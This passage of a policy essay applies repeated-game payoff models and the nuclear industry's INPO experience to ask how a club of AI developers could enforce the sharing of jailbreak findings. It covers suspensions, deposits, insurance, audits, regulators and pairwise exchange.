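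Expulsion is more credible in a club with the Forum's six members. If all six contributed equally in that example, expelling one would reduce each remaining member's net payoff from 7 to 5. Probably no single member is indispensable, though OpenAI and Anthropic come closest. Only they had a concrete route for jailbreak reports, and the most specific exchange the Forum has described concerned their findings. Losing both might well make the club no longer worthwhile for the other four.

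These signs reflect openness as well as knowledge. Google may know as much as either company but publish less of it. Microsoft, which described the Crescendo jailbreak, also sees attacks on a very wide range of software. Amazon and Meta seem easier to do without, but that judgement rests mainly on how little outsiders know about their contributions. If the judgement is right, the Forum could most credibly threaten to expel the members from which it has the least to gain.

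### What would a developer lose outside?

The unequal example assumes that the major would lose only 0.4 a period. Meta's public statements give some idea of how a large developer might regard that loss. On 15 September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded to Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown by saying that competition and legal liability give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen its security without waiting for others to do the same. He also recommended independent evaluators, adding that "other labs can just do this too".

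ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that Zuckerberg also rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and that Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. A Chinese report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says that public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped stall the White House's plan for a joint regulator. It adds that the Standards Authority is not expected to include Meta in its first round of evaluations, though its membership rules are undecided.

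Meta might still be reluctant to leave the Forum. Unlike coordinating the pace of development, receiving a rival's jailbreak doesn't restrict what a company can sell. Meta is still a member, and it signed the White House accord in the same month as Zuckerberg's statement. It has apparently not said publicly how much it values the findings it receives.

Outside the club, Meta could still sell its models and look for their weaknesses itself, but it would lose the jailbreaks, early warnings and test data that members exchange privately. This would probably be a real but bearable loss for a company with Meta's resources, and it would be smaller if rivals eventually published many of their findings.

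One of Zuckerberg's arguments makes the effect on sharing less clear. Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* reports his view that trust and alignment, meaning that a model does what its users intend, are becoming the capabilities that will set AI models apart. If he is right, other companies' safety findings are more valuable to Meta, and it would lose more by being outside the club. But its own findings would also become a competitive advantage, so it would lose more by giving them to rivals. In the equal example, doubling both the value of a contribution and the contributor's loss from making it leaves the required δ at 3/8.

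A club should also be wary of taking such statements at face value. Every member has a reason to appear indifferent to expulsion, because the others will demand less from a company they think would leave. How a developer uses the club's findings is better evidence. If its engineers add jailbreaks shared by other members to their tests within days and ask the secretariat for more, the developer probably has more to lose than its chief executive admits.

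## What can hold an indispensable member when expulsion cannot?

A club that would lose too much by expelling its major developer needs a penalty that hurts the developer without depriving the other members of its findings. The developer must also prefer taking the penalty to leaving. In the unequal example, the major developer gains only 0.4 a period from membership, so withholding information can take little from it. Stronger penalties have to involve something else the developer values, such as money, insurance or its reputation.

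### Suspension while the major keeps contributing

The club could use the milder penalty adapted earlier from Farrell and Maskin, under which the major loses access for one period but keeps sending its findings. If the club always detects withholding, the major saves 1 by withholding and loses 2 in the next period, so the penalty deters withholding if δ is at least 1/2.

The major will accept the penalty only if its δ is at least 0.8, the higher threshold worked out earlier, because it gives up 1.6 now to regain 0.4 in every later period. A less patient major would leave. The club could keep some of these less patient majors by suspending access for only three-quarters of a period. A major with a δ as low as about 0.73 would accept that penalty and still be deterred.

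Imperfect detection makes suspension much weaker. At δ = 0.9, a one-period suspension deters only if the detection probability q is at least 56%. A two-period suspension lowers this minimum to 29%, but a three-period one would make the major leave. The club can't do much better, because the major will never accept a penalty that exceeds the value of its membership. Even permanent expulsion needed a q of about 28%.

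The club would also have to watch a suspended major closely. Suppose a two-period suspension restarts if the major withholds during it. In the first period, the major has so little left to lose that the club needs a q of about 62% to keep it contributing.

Whether suspension works depends on how much the major values the small members' findings. If each small member's findings are worth x to the major, it accepts a one-period suspension when δ ≥ 0.4/x. At x = 0.5, this gives the 0.8 above. If x falls below 0.4, the major is worse off in the club than outside it, so the club has no net benefit to withhold. If the small members doubled x to 1, perhaps by each specialising in a different kind of testing, a δ of 0.4 would be enough.

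The small members lose nothing if the major accepts the penalty, but they risk losing everything if it leaves. Suppose the major has been sending half its findings and δ is 0.9. Tolerating this is worth 29 to each small member, while a return to full contributions is worth 59. Suspending the major is better for them if they think the chance of it leaving is below about 51%. If the major has been sending 90% of its findings, the chance must be below about 10%. The threat of suspension is therefore more credible against large omissions than against small ones.

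### A deposit

When a developer joins, it could place money with a bank and agree to forfeit it if an independent panel finds that it withheld a serious finding. To deter withholding, the deposit must be at least

what the member gains by withholding ÷ q.

The major saves 1 by withholding for a period, so when q is 10% the deposit has to be 10. If withholding a finding saved a developer $5 million, the deposit would be $50 million.

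When the major forfeits its deposit, the small members still receive its findings, so they have less reason to oppose the penalty. A deposit also works better than suspension against a developer that expects to win the race. Such a developer may soon have no use for the others' findings, but it will still want its money back. If the prize is large enough, though, it might be willing to lose the deposit.

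False convictions limit how large a deposit can be. If the panel convicts an honest member with probability e, the deposit needed to deter withholding is the gain from withholding divided by (q − e). With q at 10% and e at 5%, the deposit rises to 20, and an honest major would forfeit an average of 1 a period. It gains only 0.4 from membership, so it would not join. In this example, an honest major would accept a deposit large enough to deter withholding only if q is at least three and a half times e.

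The club would need to settle several terms in advance:

- The developer receives any interest, so that tying up the money costs it less.
- The bank keeps the deposit for a year or two after a member leaves, or the member could withdraw it before anyone discovered the breach.
- Forfeited money goes to outside safety research, because rivals that received it would have a reason to make accusations.
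- The panel's decision releases the money automatically, so the developer would have to sue to get it back.

A court might still refuse to enforce a forfeiture far larger than the harm the omission caused.

The hardest problem is getting the major to pay a deposit. The small members are unlikely to insist on one once they depend on the major. They have more bargaining power before it joins, because they would lose little if it refused to pay and stayed out. They can foresee that a major with no deposit at stake would send them very little. At δ = 0.9, it could cut its contributions to about 3.5% of its findings, which would leave each small member with only about 0.1 a period. But the small members would all have to insist on the deposit, since any one of them could offer the major a separate deal.

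The nuclear industry offers some evidence that money paid in advance works better than a promise to pay later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a 1975 change in American law that made nuclear operators share the cost of very large accidents, but collected their payments only afterwards. The operators did not set up an effective body to police themselves until they had suffered a major accident and begun paying premiums up front. The accident may explain the change better than the premiums do. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the case for insurance.

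### How nuclear operators policed one another

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes what followed the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania as a surprising success of self-regulation. The title echoes a remark by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). Because electricity can come from other sources, one serious accident could lead governments to close every nuclear plant.

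In December 1979, the nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected 66 sites run by 26 utilities, each every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing their report. INPO passed useful lessons to the other utilities without naming the site.

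INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and read out every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. This put a lot of pressure on executives with poor grades, but their peers also offered to lend them staff.

Plants with better grades also paid less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is owned by its policyholders and covers damage, decontamination and power interruptions at the plants. NEIL could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. A utility that left INPO had to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, no utility had ever tried this, and NEIL's board would quickly have discussed ending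 the cover of any that did.

A utility would have struggled to replace that insurance. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes the rating agency AM Best as saying that NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage" in the United States. Members also accept that they may owe large extra payments. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for a Texas plant set a premium of $1,323,600 and a retrospective premium, which the insurer can charge later, five times as large. Insurers normally use retrospective premiums to cover losses rather than to punish members, so they are only a loose precedent for a deposit.

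### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator (Austin 1988).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
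| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO's next evaluation leads to a 5, the lowest grade |
| October 1986 | Some improvement, and a 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut after reports of operators sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO's next evaluation again leads to a 5 |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board committee |

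People the company interviewed later described operators playing video games in the control room and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep. The company at first refused to let INPO see the interview records. A five-person industry panel told senior managers that they had failed to accept responsibility, but the managers continued to blame the plant's staff.

In September 1987, the NRC's chairman publicly rebuked the company's executives and said the plant would not restart soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, says the shutdown reportedly cost the company $58 million. It adds that Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after INPO's criticism was published.

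Private pressure from other executives had failed for more than two years before the regulator, the NRC, closed Peach Bottom. *Changing Business as Usual* says that a grade of 5 from INPO triggers a shutdown. That may describe later practice, but Peach Bottom kept running after its first 5. INPO gathered the evidence and took it to people who could dismiss the managers, while the NRC made delay expensive. Trout, citing Rees, says that INPO brought about the dismissals by leaking damaging information to the NRC, but Austin openly sent the NRC at least one damaging document himself.

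INPO never had to expel Philadelphia Electric. Expulsion would have made little sense because it would have left an unsafe plant with less supervision. An AI club could likewise report a major developer's problems to that developer's board, insurer or regulator while continuing to exchange findings with it.

The nuclear industry had advantages that AI developers lack. Taylor and Wolak point out that regulators limited what plant owners could earn, so taking excessive risks brought them less profit. They contrast nuclear power with finance, which governments consider too essential to shut down. AI may be becoming more like finance. Trout reports that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical to the economy and national security. A developer that expects a rescue after a disaster has less reason to police its rivals.

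INPO's contribution is also hard to separate from the regulator's. Collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level, but the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and for depending on the industry's money.

### Who could play that part for AI?

An outside stake is something a member values, other than the club's information, that depends on its standing in the club. Suppose the major in the unequal example values a certificate of good standing at 2 a period and loses it for four periods after a guilty finding. At δ = 0.9, that loss is worth about 6.2, so a q of 16% would deter the major. If each further breach added four more periods, a q of about 22% would also keep the major contributing while it waited to regain the certificate, so the small members would receive its findings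 throughout.

Insurance does not yet give AI developers such a stake. Trout found that the AI insurance on offer in 2025 covered only small to medium product accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a company policy. Insurers of those risks have little reason to ask whether a developer shares findings about biological weapons. Trout thinks governments would have to require cover for catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer owned by a few major developers. His proposal would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owned outright.

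A requirement to hold insurance may not be enough. American nuclear operators already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals handle shared risks better, though one accident is weak evidence.

Auditors are closer to being available, because the White House accord commits each signatory to hire one, but it does not require the auditor to check what a company shares with its rivals. Standards for such work are also immature. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders what AI security most needed. Better sharing of information and incidents came second in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh. Three of the authors work for a company that sells such audits.

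California has gone further. Random Lengths News reports that the state has passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026 would make independent testing compulsory and let the state order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency. The shutdown power would resemble the one the NRC used at Peach Bottom, but the recommendations are not yet law.

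Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for independent evaluation, rapid incident reporting and "significant penalties", which a new regulator would enforce. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published a bill or said which companies the law would cover. Neither the Australian plan nor the Californian one, as reported, requires developers to share findings with rivals. A regulator could still inspect a developer more often after a club found that it had withheld findings.

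Large customers could act without new laws. A bank or government department could buy models only from developers in good standing with the club. But a customer that needs the best model may be tempted to overlook a bad report about its developer, just as the small members of the unequal club are. An outside stake is therefore credible only if whoever controls it can do without the developer.

### Telling the public or a regulator

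A club could also announce that a developer had withheld a serious finding. At δ = 0.9 and q = 10%, the announcement would deter the major only if the major stood to lose about 11 from it. Whether publicity would do that much damage is uncertain, and probably depends on whether the omission had harmed anyone.

Publicity and enforcement can also punish members for being open. The honest major in the unequal example gains only 0.4 per period, so if contributing raises its expected losses from lawsuits, fines or bad press by more than that, it is better off leaving. A developer that stays may stop investigating problems it would have to report.

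INPO kept its grades confidential but told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. An AI club could similarly keep the contents of members' reports secret but let its panel reveal that a member had failed to report something. A member that reported a dangerous weakness promptly would have nothing to fear from this rule, and the panel would not have to publish a technique that attackers could use.

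The law would have to support that distinction. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use some voluntarily disclosed information against the company that provided it. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding them for frontier AI companies. The government has agreed to explore similar protections but, as Piper Alderman points out, did not promise any in its November announcement. Until it does, a developer has reason to worry that a candid report could be used against it.

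The other members may also prefer to keep a breach quiet. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and evidence of failings at both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, the case settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear plant owners, who feared more bad publicity. AI developers also share a reputation, so the independent panel, rather than the members, should decide when to make a breach public.

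### Trading in pairs

Members could exchange findings under separate agreements with each partner. If one member cheated another, the victim would withhold its findings from the offender alone, without needing a vote, and everyone else would keep trading. Because each member would decide for itself, the arrangement would also look less like a group boycott, provided the members had not agreed to retaliate together.

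In the equal example, suppose the cost of 3 divides evenly among a member's four partners. A member who cuts off one partner saves 0.75 a period but loses findings worth 2, so sharing still requires a δ of at least 3/8.

An indispensable member is harder to discipline. If the major sends a small member only half its findings, they are still worth 3 to the small member, which risks losing them if it cuts the major off completely. The small member could instead respond in proportion, by sending half of its own. If all four small members did this, the major would receive 1 a period instead of 2 and would net −0.1, so it would have to restore its contributions or leave. If it restored them, it would net −0.6 for one period, while the small members were still sending half, and then 0.4 a period as before. The major would do this if δ were at least 0.6, whereas after a full suspension δ would have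 to be at least 0.8.

This assumes all four small members notice the shortfall. A small member acting alone can take away at most 0.5 a period. The major could also send each partner a different half of its findings, and none would see the whole pattern unless they compared what they had received. A sympathetic partner could undermine the penalty by passing the others' findings to the major.

Pairwise exchange would also lead to more mistakes. In a club of five, a secretariat judges five members each period, but in pairwise exchange each member judges the four others, which makes 20 judgements. If each judgement has a 5% chance of producing a false accusation and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a period rises from 23% to 64%. A member that lost access unfairly might then retaliate, and two honest partners could stop trading with each other.

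Among AI developers, the mutual testing between OpenAI and Anthropic comes closest to a pairwise exchange.

| Substitute | What it needs | Do AI developers have it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension with continued contribution | A patient major that values the others' findings, and close monitoring | No published rule provides for it |
| Deposit | A neutral holder, an independent panel and few false accusations | No known example |
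| Insurance | An insurer that covers catastrophes and is hard to replace | Not in 2025, when policies covered smaller accidents |
| Auditor's certificate | Auditors who check contributions, and others who act on the result | Partly: auditors are due under the accord, but with no duty to check sharing |
| Customers' contracts | Buyers willing to give up a preferred model | Possible, but no known requirement |
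| Regulator | Power to act on the club's findings | Proposals in Australia and California |
| Public disclosure | Independent decisions and protection for honest reports | No published procedure, and no promised protection in Australia's plan |
| Pairwise exchange | Partners that can each tell what the other withholds | Partly: OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models |
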